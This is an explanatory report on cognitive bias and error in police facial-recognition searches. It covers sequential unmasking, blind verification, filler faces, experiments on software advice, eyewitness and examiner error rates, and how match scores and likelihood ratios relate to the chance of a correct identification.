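In 2021 the psychologists Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published a method called Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded, or LSU-E. It expands an earlier method, which was for comparing fingerprints, handwriting and similar evidence, to cover forensic decisions of any kind. "Unmasking" means revealing information to the examiner one piece at a time, in a planned order based on how strongly each piece pushes people towards a conclusion (its biasing power), how little room it leaves for interpretation (its objectivity) and how much the task requires it (its relevance).

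Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet. Staff rate each piece of information from 1 to 5, and a high rating means the examiner should see it late or not at all. The table gives some of the worksheet's suggested ratings, and the last column applies them to faces.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When a face examiner would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
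| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | First, and alone |
| Rankings and other output from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 | After recording a decision |
| Suspect's background, such as criminal history | 4 | 4 | 5 | Never |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 | Never, when verifying |

The ratings are judgements informed by experiments, few of which involved faces. Still, the ratings distinguish a criminal record, which is irrelevant to whether two faces match, from a score, which is relevant but likely to sway the examiner.

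Put together with Stewart and Kukucka's advice on face searches, the full procedure would run as follows:

1. A colleague runs the search, hides the scores and any personal details, and shuffles the candidates.
2. The examiner studies the probe image alone and writes down which features are visible and how clear they are.
3. The examiner compares the candidates with the probe image one at a time, after a reminder that the wanted person may not be among them.
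4. The examiner records a decision and the reasons for it.
5. The colleague reveals the scores and the original ranking.
6. The examiner may change the decision, but must log the change and justify it.
7. Another trained person, who does not know the examiner's answer, repeats the comparison.

An examiner might reject candidate 6 at 10.14 because the earlobes differ, learn at 10.20 that he had the highest score, and accept him at 10.22, writing that the camera angle could explain the difference. She may be right, but a defence lawyer who reads the log can see that she changed her mind after seeing the score, and can ask another expert about the camera angle. An ordinary file would contain only her acceptance and perhaps a few features that matched.

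Stewart and Kukucka also describe a more cautious version, in which the examiner never sees the scores. They accept that revealing scores after the decision might not prevent bias, though it would make the influence easier to see.

The right order may not protect a weak first judgement. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, asked people to determine the manner of death in cases of a single gunshot wound. Participants relied more on the surrounding story than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and those who had reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the story. The researchers explain that an autopsy reveals little about the manner of death in such cases. A blurred probe image could likewise tell a face examiner little, and a high score might then decide the examiner's conclusion even if it was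 seen last.

### Blind verification

Verification is blind when the person checking a match does not know what the original examiner decided. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that checkers who know the decision are inclined to agree with it.

Suppose an officer called Ames wrongly accepts 300 of 1,000 pairs of lookalikes, and her colleague Boyd is just as good at the task. If Boyd checks the pairs without knowing her answers, and his mistakes are unrelated to hers, he will catch 210 of her mistakes and they will both approve the other 90. That is 9% of the pairs, as in the earlier example of an officer and her supervisor. If Boyd instead knows her answers and goes along with 80% of her acceptances, he will catch only 60 and they will both approve 240, or 24%, even though the force still pays for two checks.

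The 9% figure is too low because some lookalikes would fool almost anyone. Suppose half the pairs are easy and each officer wrongly accepts 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each wrongly accepts 50%. Each officer's overall error rate is still 30%, but the share of pairs that both wrongly accept rises to 13%. Blind verification stops Boyd from copying Ames, but the same pair of photographs can still mislead them both.

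A second check also loses some correct matches. If each officer independently accepts 80% of the image pairs that show the same person, both will accept only 64%. A force could send disagreements to a third examiner, at further cost, or treat them as leads too weak to act on without other evidence.

Boyd must also be unable to guess what Ames decided. If his queue contains only matches that she accepted, he already knows her answer. To prevent this, the force would have to mix in pairs that she rejected, or pairs known to show different people.

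### Known innocents in the candidate list

When a witness picks one of the known innocents in a photo array, police know that the witness is wrong. A face search offers no such check, because every candidate is a possible suspect. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of all-suspect line-ups as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They suggest adding faces of similar-looking people who could not have committed the crime, for instance because they were already dead.

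These additions, usually called fillers, would let a force estimate errors it otherwise never sees. Suppose each list has 20 faces, five of them fillers that the examiner cannot tell from the rest. Over 200 searches she picks a filler 10 times. If each innocent person among the other 15 faces is as likely to be picked as a filler, she has probably picked an innocent person about 30 times. If she made 90 identifications from those 15 faces, roughly a third of them are wrong.

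The force would not know which third, but it would learn that this examiner's matches need much stronger support than anyone had assumed. A court would learn this too if the force disclosed the figures.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how hard the fillers are to reject. The software picks the closest lookalikes from a gallery that may hold millions of faces, whereas a force might have only a few thousand photographs of people who were dead at the time of the crime. Fillers from such a small pool would usually be easier to reject, which would make the examiner look more accurate than she is. A force could widen the pool with people who were in prison that day, if its custody records are reliable.

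Fillers may also change how examiners decide. Quigley-McBride and colleagues lower their rating of how strongly a suspect's sample biases an examiner from 4 to 2 when the examiner sees it among fillers in an "evidence lineup". They attribute this to examiners becoming more conservative. That probably means fewer false matches, but more cautious examiners may also miss more true matches, and they are not necessarily better at telling people apart.

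### Experiments on how and when people see the software's answer

No published study appears to have tested the full procedure on police officers running face searches. The closest evidence comes from volunteers in Germany, who decided whether two photographs showed the same man.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) report three preregistered experiments, whose plans they published before collecting data. The photographs were clear and closely cropped, and the advice came from real software that was right about 93% of the time.

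- In the first experiment, 94 people judged 192 pairs. They had no advice for a quarter of them. For the rest, the researchers described the software as 95% accurate, as 70% accurate or not at all, although it was the same software throughout. People did better with advice than without it when they believed the software was 95% accurate or knew nothing about its accuracy. When the advice was wrong, they did worse than people with no advice.
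- In the second, 78 people judged sets in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different men. The proportion had no significant effect on their accuracy, but when different men were rare, people leaned towards answering "match".
- In the third, 75 people saw the software's verdict either alone or with a similarity percentage. The percentage raised their accuracy by only 1.13% and made them more certain of their answers. It did not help them to reject wrong verdicts.

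The third result bears most directly on police searches. Seeing a similarity percentage made people more certain but no better at spotting the software's mistakes, although the percentage looks like extra information for judging its answer. On average, people who received advice were never more accurate than the software alone, though some individuals were.

Everyone in those experiments saw the advice and the faces together. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) also reports three preregistered experiments, but these varied the timing of the advice. When 80 people could choose whether to see the software's verdict, they asked for it on about 27% of pairs and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. Another 77 people always saw the verdict but could ask for the similarity percentage. They seem to have asked when they already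 doubted the verdict, and they then followed the verdict less, even when it was right. Neither arrangement improved overall accuracy.

The last experiment, with 86 people, comes closest to sequential unmasking. Participants answered on their own, and the software's verdict appeared only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. The results, scaled up to 1,000 pairs, look like this:

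| Outcome per 1,000 pairs | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown after a contrary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software right, final answer wrong | 56 | 40 |
| Software wrong, person saw its verdict and accepted it | 21 | 9 |
| Software wrong, person had already made the same mistake | Not measurable | 19 |
| All wrong answers | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant. When the software wrongly contradicted a correct answer, people who had answered first kept their answer 84% of the time. But they also made 19 of the software's mistakes on their own, and because they agreed with it, no verdict prompted them to look again. In total they shared 28 of its errors, compared with 21 for people who saw the verdict from the start.

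So answering first did not clearly make people more accurate, and it did not rid their answers of the software's errors. It did make the errors easier to understand, because in those 19 cases a reviewer would know that the person had misjudged the faces without prompting from the software. When someone sees the verdict from the start, a reviewer cannot tell whether they made the same mistake independently or copied it.

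The experiment differs from police work in ways that could matter. Participants judged single pairs of good photographs and saw a plain verdict, whereas an officer may face a list of lookalikes and a poor still from a shop camera. The software was wrong on only three pairs in every block of 40, so the figures for bad advice come from very few faces.

### Rules that impose part of the procedure

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, police may not act on an identification from a remote biometric system, such as a face search, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponed the duties for this class of system, including those for law enforcement, to 2 December 2027.

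EU or national lawmakers can also remove the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate. Where the requirement does apply, "separately" suggests independent work, but the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer or of the score. An explanatory passage in the Act allows the operator to be one of the two, and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. A force could therefore follow the rule and still get a result much closer to Boyd's 24% than to his 9%.

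Rules in Detroit and Indiana apply later, forbidding police to arrest someone on the basis of a search and a photo array alone. Detroit adopted its rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested. Detroit police also need independent evidence linking a search candidate to the crime before they can put that person in an array, because a lookalike chosen by software can mislead the witness.

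An arrest rule of this kind guards against a wrong face comparison by requiring police to look for evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone records or stolen goods. That protects an innocent person whose resemblance to the offender would fool two blind examiners as easily as one. The rule doesn't improve the comparison itself or help a reviewer find out how the officer chose the face, so a force would have reason to adopt both kinds of rule.

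### Cost, lost information and live alerts

Employing separate staff to run searches, examine faces and verify matches would cost money, and a small force may have only one trained user on duty. But even an extra ten-minute comparison for each of the 25,000 or so monthly searches of the Police National Database would take only some 4,200 hours a month, or roughly 28 full-time staff for the whole country. Most searches would need less time, because only accepted matches require verification. Software could also hide the scores and shuffle the faces, so a colleague would not have to.

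Shuffling a long list removes the ranking that points an examiner to the most likely faces, so she may have to study 200 candidates with equal care. Stewart and Kukucka cite evidence that longer lists make people less accurate, so a force that shuffles would do well to shorten its lists too.

It is also unclear how well forces would follow the procedure. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say that more forensic laboratories are adopting sequential unmasking but that few have published accounts of how they do it. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene examination, finds it unclear how investigators could apply LSU-E there. In a face search, an examiner who dislikes explaining changes of mind could mark every plausible candidate "possible" and wait for the scores. The log would then show the steps in the correct order, even though the examiner had made no real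 decision before seeing the scores. This also matters in court, because mock jurors in one experiment gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures against bias.

Some critics object that the procedure withholds good information, because an officer who ignores software that is usually right will make avoidable mistakes. Stewart and Kukucka answer a similar argument about background information by saying that such information can lead examiners to the right decision for the wrong reasons. Their answer is convincing for a criminal record but less so for a score, which the software calculates from the faces themselves.

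A match score is more useful if the officer sees it after making an independent judgement. Kokje and colleagues cite research in which combining the separate judgements of one facial examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy. Much of that benefit disappears if the examiner has already adjusted her opinion to fit the score. Waiting for the officer's judgement delays the score by a few minutes, which rarely matters in a search of recorded images.

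A few minutes is too long for a live alert, because the person may have walked away. The officer also knows from the alert that the score exceeded the threshold. The system could hide the exact number, and a force could occasionally send operators false alerts to see whether they notice. But an officer about to approach someone wanted for a stabbing needs to know about the stabbing, although it has no bearing on whether the faces match. A force could divide the work, so that an operator who sees only the two faces records a decision before a colleague on the street learns why the person is wanted.

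## How often people misidentify faces without a computer

Psychologists have tested recognition from memory and face matching separately, and people make many mistakes at both with strangers' faces. Critics who say that match scores displace officers' judgement assume that this judgement was valuable.

### Eyewitness confidence

*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA tests overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States between 1989 and 2016, and that mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in more than 70% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often witnesses are wrong, because it leaves out the witnesses who were right. To get an error rate, researchers stage or film a crime and then show people a line-up containing either the culprit or an innocent lookalike in his place.

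In one such experiment, by Brewer and Wells, half the line-ups contained the culprit. Among witnesses who picked somebody, those who were 90% to 100% confident were right 84.9% of the time, while those who were 20% confident or less were right 26.6% of the time.

These figures count the choice of a filler as a mistake, although in a real case police would discard that choice at once. Wixted and Wells therefore think that courts should ask how often the suspect is guilty when a witness picks the suspect. They calculate it separately for each level of confidence:

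accuracy = guilty suspects picked ÷ (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

They reanalysed three older experiments this way. On average, the most confident witnesses were right 97.0% of the time and the least confident 61.4%. Picking at random would have been right about 50% of the time in two of the experiments and 67% in the third, so the least confident witnesses did little better than chance. Earlier researchers had found an average correlation of only 0.37 between confidence and accuracy in the same data. Low correlations like this one helped to persuade several American courts that a witness's confidence is almost no guide to accuracy.

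The 97% figure applies only to a witness's first identification, made under what Wixted and Wells call "pristine" conditions:

- The line-up has one suspect, and everybody else in it is a filler.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- Someone warns the witness that the offender may not be there.
- The person running the line-up does not know who the suspect is.
- The witness says how confident they are straight away.

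The second condition is hard to meet after a face search, because the software picks suspects for their likeness to an image of the offender. Wixted and Wells suggest choosing fillers by their likeness to that image too, instead of by the witness's verbal description. The same problem arises with artists' sketches. Michael McAlister became a suspect in a sexual assault because he resembled a composite sketch that the victim had helped make. She identified him, and he spent 29 years in prison before he was exonerated in 2015.

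Police often fail to meet these conditions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes a commentary by Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, who argue that confidence can still indicate accuracy when the conditions aren't met. That may be true on average, but confident witnesses can be wrong far more often when the suspect stands out.

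### Why a witness gets only one fair test

Jennifer Thompson, who was raped in North Carolina in 1984, studied a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before she said of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." Every man in the set was a suspect. She grew more confident after the police encouraged her, and she firmly identified Cotton at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked his photograph.

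She was probably sincere. In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" makes mistaken witnesses much more confident, and also changes their memory of how confident they were before they heard it. Most deny that the remark affected them. Police can't recover the original level of confidence by asking later, so they have to write it down when the witness makes the identification.

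Testing a witness's memory of a suspect changes that memory. *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, a 2021 paper by Wixted, Wells, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus and the law professor Brandon Garrett, explains why. A line-up leaves the witness with a memory of the suspect's face, so the face feels more familiar the next time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. In court, the witness may recognise the defendant from the line-up rather than from the crime. The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* gives the example of Flores, a man on death row in the United States. A witness picked no one from a line-up that included him, but by the time of the trial had no doubt that he was the culprit.

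By this standard, Trooper Glover's certainty at Brathwaite's trial should have counted for very little. His reaction on first seeing the photograph would have been better evidence, though still weak.

A stored pair of images does not wear out like this, because a force can always show it to a fresh examiner.

### Police officers as witnesses

Courts often trust police officers more than other witnesses. In the Netherlands, a judge can convict on one officer's sworn statement but not on one civilian's. *The Thin Blue Line-Up* (Vredeveldt and van Koppen, 2016) reviews the research on whether officers deserve this trust. It mentions a lawyer who wrongly claimed that working night shifts gives officers better night vision.

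Police officers seem to remember more about crimes than civilians do. In several studies they reported more correct details about offenders, weapons and vehicles, though not about bystanders or surroundings. After watching a film of a stabbing, 39% of officers picked the right knife from a set of eight, compared with 19% of civilians. In another experiment, which showed a drug deal in a hotel lobby, 85% of civilians but only 55% of uniformed officers could later pick out a painting that had been on the wall.

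This advantage does not extend to faces. Most studies found that officers and civilians were about equally accurate at line-ups, and a few found that officers picked innocent people more often, perhaps because they were more willing to pick somebody. Detectives who specialised in covert observation were better at identifying an offender who was in the line-up, but only one study had tested them. Officers were no more confident than civilians about their choices, but in some studies their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right, so the 97% figure may not apply to them.

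Most of the civilians in these studies were undergraduates, so the comparison is rough, but later work has not overturned it. Tupper and colleagues presented data as evidence of a police advantage. Reisberg and Pezdek (2024) reanalysed those data in *Police officers have no advantage over civilians when making identifications* and found no advantage, in line with 12 earlier studies.

All of this concerns strangers. People are very good at recognising faces they know well, so an officer who has arrested Daniel six times will find it much easier to recognise him on shop footage. In cases such as Bogie's, however, an officer may claim to know a face he has hardly seen.

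### Recall of an armed encounter

An officer who has to act during a crime may remember less of it than one who watches. Hope, Blocksidge and colleagues (2015), in *Memory and the Operational Witness*, tested this with 76 Canadian officers, who went in pairs through a four-minute staged hostage incident. One officer in each pair carried a training gun with blanks and responded as if on duty, while the other stood alongside and watched. At the end, the hostage-taker turned on them and threw out his hands, but his gun stayed in his waistband.

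Of the 39 officers in the active role, 33 fired. After waiting about 45 minutes in silence, everyone wrote an account and then answered 94 detailed questions. The active officers gave about seven fewer correct details of the confrontation than the observers did, and their higher heart rates suggested that stress accounted for much of the difference. The written accounts were at least 92% accurate in both roles, but answers to the detailed questions were only 57% accurate. On questions about the man's weapon, active officers were right 55% of the time and observers 71%.

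In their written accounts, 18% of the officers said that the man had pointed a gun at them, which he never did. Observers made this mistake about as often as active officers, so having to respond does not explain it. Hope and colleagues had designed the scene to make officers expect a pointed gun, and some apparently remembered what they expected.

No one in the experiment was asked to identify the hostage-taker. In an earlier study, Hope's team found that officers who had exerted themselves hard before and during an encounter were less likely to identify someone they had met in it.

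### Body-worn video and recall

Video can correct mistakes like the pointed gun, but an officer who watches it may stop reporting anything the camera missed. In *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020), 97 students watched a theft in a virtual bar while a simulated chest camera recorded it. The camera had a narrower view than the headset and did not turn with their heads. A week later, students who watched the recording gave fuller and more accurate accounts than those who watched an unrelated video. But when students who had already written a statement saw the recording, they removed not just errors but also true details, because the camera had not captured those details.

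A statement edited this way will agree closely with the video, and a supervisor may take this as confirmation. Anderson et al. (2025) note that some officers want to watch the footage first because they fear that inconsistencies will damage their credibility.

Vredeveldt and Kesteloo ran a field experiment with about 100 Dutch officers, who arrested an aggressive suspect in a training exercise. Some wrote a report from memory, then revised it after seeing their footage. The revised reports were more accurate and complete. The researchers recommend that officers keep the first version and note which point in the footage prompted each change. Forensic psychologists want face examiners to log their changes of mind in much the same way.

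In a smaller American study, 11 officers wrote use-of-force reports from memory. *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, by Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues, gives an average of 2.63 minor and 5.4 moderate errors per report.

These experiments measured what people reported about events, so they do not show whether watching footage makes an officer better at picking the right face from a photo array. The footage may simply replace the officer's memory of the face with the camera's image.

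### Matching strangers' faces

People make mistakes on more than 10% of pairs when matching unfamiliar faces, according to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020).

People who check faces for a living are not necessarily better at it. For *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of those that showed the right person. They did no better than students, and on a standard test with pairs of photographs they did no better than the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but they were not the ones with the most experience or training.

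White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task much closer to a police search. Software searched a large store of passport photographs and produced lists of eight candidates, and people decided whether the person in the probe image was among them. Students were wrong on more than half the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who compare faces slowly and in detail, were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

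The examiners were still wrong about 30% of the time. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites this experiment and later work by Towler and colleagues for a similar average error rate on simulated searches, and adds that individual examiners varied widely. The lists were much harder than ordinary pairs because they were full of lookalikes. Howard and colleagues note that many of the mistakes involved choosing someone from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image.

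### Examiners, super-recognisers and software

Some people are good at recognising faces without any training, and psychologists call the best of them super-recognisers. Davis, Forrest and colleagues (2018), in *Identification from CCTV*, tested members of a London police unit of super-recognisers, as well as front-line officers who regularly identified suspects from footage. Both groups were better than normal with strangers' faces, and they beat ordinary volunteers at finding actors in film of a crowd. Officers who identify many suspects may therefore be unusually good at it, but a court needs to know how the particular officer giving evidence scored.

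In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared people with software in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 20 pairs of deliberately difficult photographs to 184 people. Everyone rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The researchers scored them by the chance that a randomly chosen true pair would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. On this scale guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The median scores were:

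| Group | People tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Four algorithms were also run on the same test. The oldest, from 2015, scored 0.68, level with the students, and the newest, from 2017, scored 0.96, above the typical examiner. The examiners had up to three months and could use their usual tools, whereas the students took the test in one session. Some of the gap between examiners and students therefore comes from working conditions.

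*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler and colleagues, 2023) found that examiners, super-recognisers and software could reach equal accuracy in different ways. The evidence included a proficiency test taken by 27 forensic departments in 14 countries. Super-recognisers worked fast, leaned towards answering "same person" and were extremely confident in some of their false matches, while examiners worked slowly and tended to avoid false matches. So two experts with the same overall score could pose quite different risks to an innocent suspect.

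The 2018 contest between people and software is now mainly of historical interest. By 2025 and 2026, researchers had shifted from asking whether people could beat the software toward asking which of its mistakes people could catch. The German experiments by Kokje and colleagues had discouraging results on the second question.

*A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers used two algorithms with a joint accuracy of 93.5% and showed members of the public 543 pairs of faces without the software's answers. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their responses. The groups of three wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of the pairs that showed different people, whereas the software had wrongly accepted more than half of those pairs. But the groups also rejected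 about 30% of the pairs that showed the same person.

This suggests that untrained people can catch many of a program's false matches if they judge the faces without seeing its answer. An officer working alone may catch fewer, because averaging three people's opinions removes some individual mistakes. The two algorithms had also learned from the same collection of photographs, and a better program's only false matches might be lookalikes that people would accept too.

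### Race and training

People tend to find faces of another race harder to tell apart. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found only partial evidence of this. White participants were wrong on 10% of pairs of white faces and 45% of pairs of black faces. Black participants were wrong on 4% of pairs of black faces and 55% of pairs of white faces. Asian participants, however, did slightly better with black faces than with Asian ones. Such large and uneven differences may partly reflect which pairs the researchers chose.

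Short courses do not seem to make people much better at identifying faces. Vredeveldt and van Koppen cite several studies in which training failed to improve memory for faces. Stewart and Kukucka think it is unclear whether training makes a meaningful difference to face matching. The examiners' better results could come from long practice under supervision, from their methods or from the kind of person who takes the job. A police force that wants accurate users would probably gain more by testing applicants and choosing the best than by sending everyone on a course.

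### Why the error rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to set the confident eyewitness's 3% beside the facial examiner's 30% and conclude that memory is better than matching. The two figures measure different things:

| Study | Task | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wixted and Wells | Picking a remembered offender from a line-up | At the highest confidence, 3% of suspects picked were innocent; at the lowest, 39% |
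| White and colleagues, 2014 | Comparing a person with a photograph | 14% of wrong photographs accepted; 6% of right ones rejected |
| White and colleagues, 2015 | Finding a person in a list of eight | About half of lists for students and passport officers; about 30% for examiners |
| Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues | Judging a pair of faces, in averaged groups of three | Under 5% of false pairs accepted; about 30% of true pairs rejected |

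The 3% covers only witnesses who picked the suspect with full confidence, whereas the 30% covers every examiner on every list, however unsure they were.

The share of photographs that show the right person matters just as much. Suppose passport officers see 1,000 photographs, half of which show the right person. At the error rates in the 2014 study, they would accept 470 right photographs and 70 wrong ones, so 87% of their acceptances would be correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 showed the right person, the same proportion as in a list of 20 candidates that includes the offender, officers with the same error rates would accept 47 right photographs and 133 wrong ones. Only 26% of their acceptances would be correct.

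The same arithmetic applies to eyewitnesses. If the most confident witnesses are right 97% of the time when half of all line-ups contain the offender, they would be right about 92% of the time if a quarter did and about 78% if one in ten did, assuming witnesses choose in the same way throughout. Nobody knows what proportion of police line-ups contain the offender, and it probably varies with how much evidence a force requires before putting a suspect in one.

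Image quality also differs. Passport photographs are sharp and taken from the front, while a still from a shop camera may show half a face under a cap. Stewart and Kukucka point out that the examiners made errors about 30% of the time even with better pictures than investigators usually have. But an investigator can also check a suspect's alibi, while the volunteers in these experiments had only the faces.

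No published study appears to have compared officers' recall of an event with decisions about the same event made using match scores. The body-worn video experiments compare memory with footage but involve no face search, and the experiments on software advice do not test memory. Researchers could stage a theft in front of officers and a shop camera. The officers who saw it would try to pick the thief from a photo array, while others compared the camera's image with a candidate list, with or without scores. Half the arrays and lists would have to omit the thief. The researchers could show the camera's image to any number of new officers, but they could test each officer who saw the theft only once.

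## What a match score says about identity

When the software gives a face a match score of 93%, the chance that this is the right man could be 4% or 99%. It depends on how often the software gives such a score to two different people, how many people it searched and how likely the right man was to be among them. The score shows none of these things, but an investigator who sees "93%" beside a face may read it as a 93% chance that this is the right man.

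### From two templates to a score

A template usually contains hundreds of numbers. Many programs compare two templates by treating each as an arrow and measuring how closely their directions match. Suppose a template had only two numbers, and the probe image gave (0.6, 0.8) while a custody photograph gave (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the two first numbers, multiplying the two second numbers and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, whereas two identical templates would give 1.

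One vendor might display 0.96 as "96%", while another might use a scale from 0, for arrows pointing in opposite directions, to 100, and display the same pair as "98%". The ACLU of Florida notes that some products use percentages and others a scale up to 1,000. The result that led Florida police to Willie Lynch in 2015 had one star.

Each product scores matches on its own scale, so scores from different products can't be compared. Police filming ferry passengers at Holyhead used a threshold of 0.64, according to the government log *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. Essex Police used 55, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). Nobody could tell from those two numbers which force was stricter. Robert Dillon's "93%" and the "100% match" that wrongly identified Jason Killinger were also each a position on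 one product's scale.

### False matches and misses

Two error rates describe how a threshold performs. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases misses.

Users can get the match threshold badly wrong. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, and Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work.

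The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off in Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the program that searches the UK's Police National Database. Researchers photographed 401 actors, extras and police cadets several times each, and built a gallery of about 180,000 images, almost all from police custody. They searched the gallery for each person both with and without that person's reference photograph in it.

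| Threshold | Person in the gallery: search missed them | Person not in the gallery: search returned somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The last column counts whole searches, each of which involves about 180,000 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.75, the false match rate works out at a little under 1 in a million comparisons, but 13.1% of searches, or about one in eight, still produced a wrong candidate, even with this small gallery.

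### A search of ten million faces

Suppose police search a gallery of 10 million people for a man caught on a shop camera. The false match rate is 1 in a million. There is a 50% chance that the man is in the gallery, and if he is, the system finds him 90% of the time. These numbers are invented.

About 10 innocent people will score above the threshold, because 10 million × 1 in a million = 10. The expected number of culprits above it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If an officer picks one of the candidates at random, the chance that he is the culprit is:

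0.45 ÷ (10 + 0.45) = about 4%

The top candidate is more likely to be the culprit than a random candidate is, because culprits tend to score higher than strangers. But the top candidate can be the culprit in at most 45% of such searches. In the other 55%, the culprit is either absent or missed, and an innocent person would nearly always rank first.

The next table changes only the size of the gallery.

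| People in the gallery | Innocent people expected above the threshold | Chance of at least one | Chance that a random candidate is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 31% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.9% | 4% |

The comparison makes small galleries look better than they are, because they are less likely to contain the culprit. If the chance that he was among the 10,000 were only 5%, the 98% would fall to 82%. A small gallery of people with some connection to the crime would still be much better to search than a national one.

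Nobody knows how often the culprit is in a real gallery. About 98% of Police Scotland's retrospective searches produced no potential match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Either most of the wanted people were not on file or the pictures were too poor to match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a police inspection, reports that 74% of UK searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. The Scottish figure may count only faces that an officer accepted, which would explain much of the gap.

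### The same answer from a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a result is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. Here the result is a score above the threshold, which has a probability of 0.9 if the candidate is the culprit and 0.000001 if he is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.000001 = 900,000.

That has to be combined with the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looked at the score. The culprit had a 50% chance of being one of 10 million people, so the odds for any particular one of them were about 1 in 20 million. Multiplying the two gives:

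900,000 × 1/20,000,000 = 0.045

Odds of 0.045 to 1 are the same 4% as before.

A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that such a score is 900,000 times more probable if the defendant is the man on camera than if he is not. Jurors might well take this to mean that the odds are 900,000 to 1 that he is the man, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

Other evidence can change the result. Suppose phone records show that the culprit is one of 100 people, including the candidate. His prior odds are now 1 to 99, and the same score raises them to about 9,000 to 1. A rule requiring evidence independent of the man's appearance therefore protects people better than a warning about the software does.

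### Alerts from a live camera

Live alerts can be much more reliable than candidates from a large gallery. Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 80% of those 10 and raises 1 false alert for every 10,000 passers-by. Police can expect 8 true alerts and 5 false ones, so an alert has about a 62% chance of being right.

The likelihood ratio for an alert is 0.8 ÷ 0.0001 = 8,000, far lower than the 900,000 in the gallery search. But the prior odds that a passer-by is on the watchlist are about 1 in 5,000, much higher than 1 in 20 million. If only one wanted person walked past instead of ten, police could expect 0.8 true alerts and 5 false ones, so only 14% of alerts would be correct.

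Recent British deployments have produced far fewer false alerts than this. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, with a false alert for about 1 in 300,000 faces. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial by London's rail police that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, but no arrests directly from facial recognition. A system can have a very low false alert rate and still lead to no arrests if no wanted people pass the camera. These figures also don't count wanted people whom the software missed.

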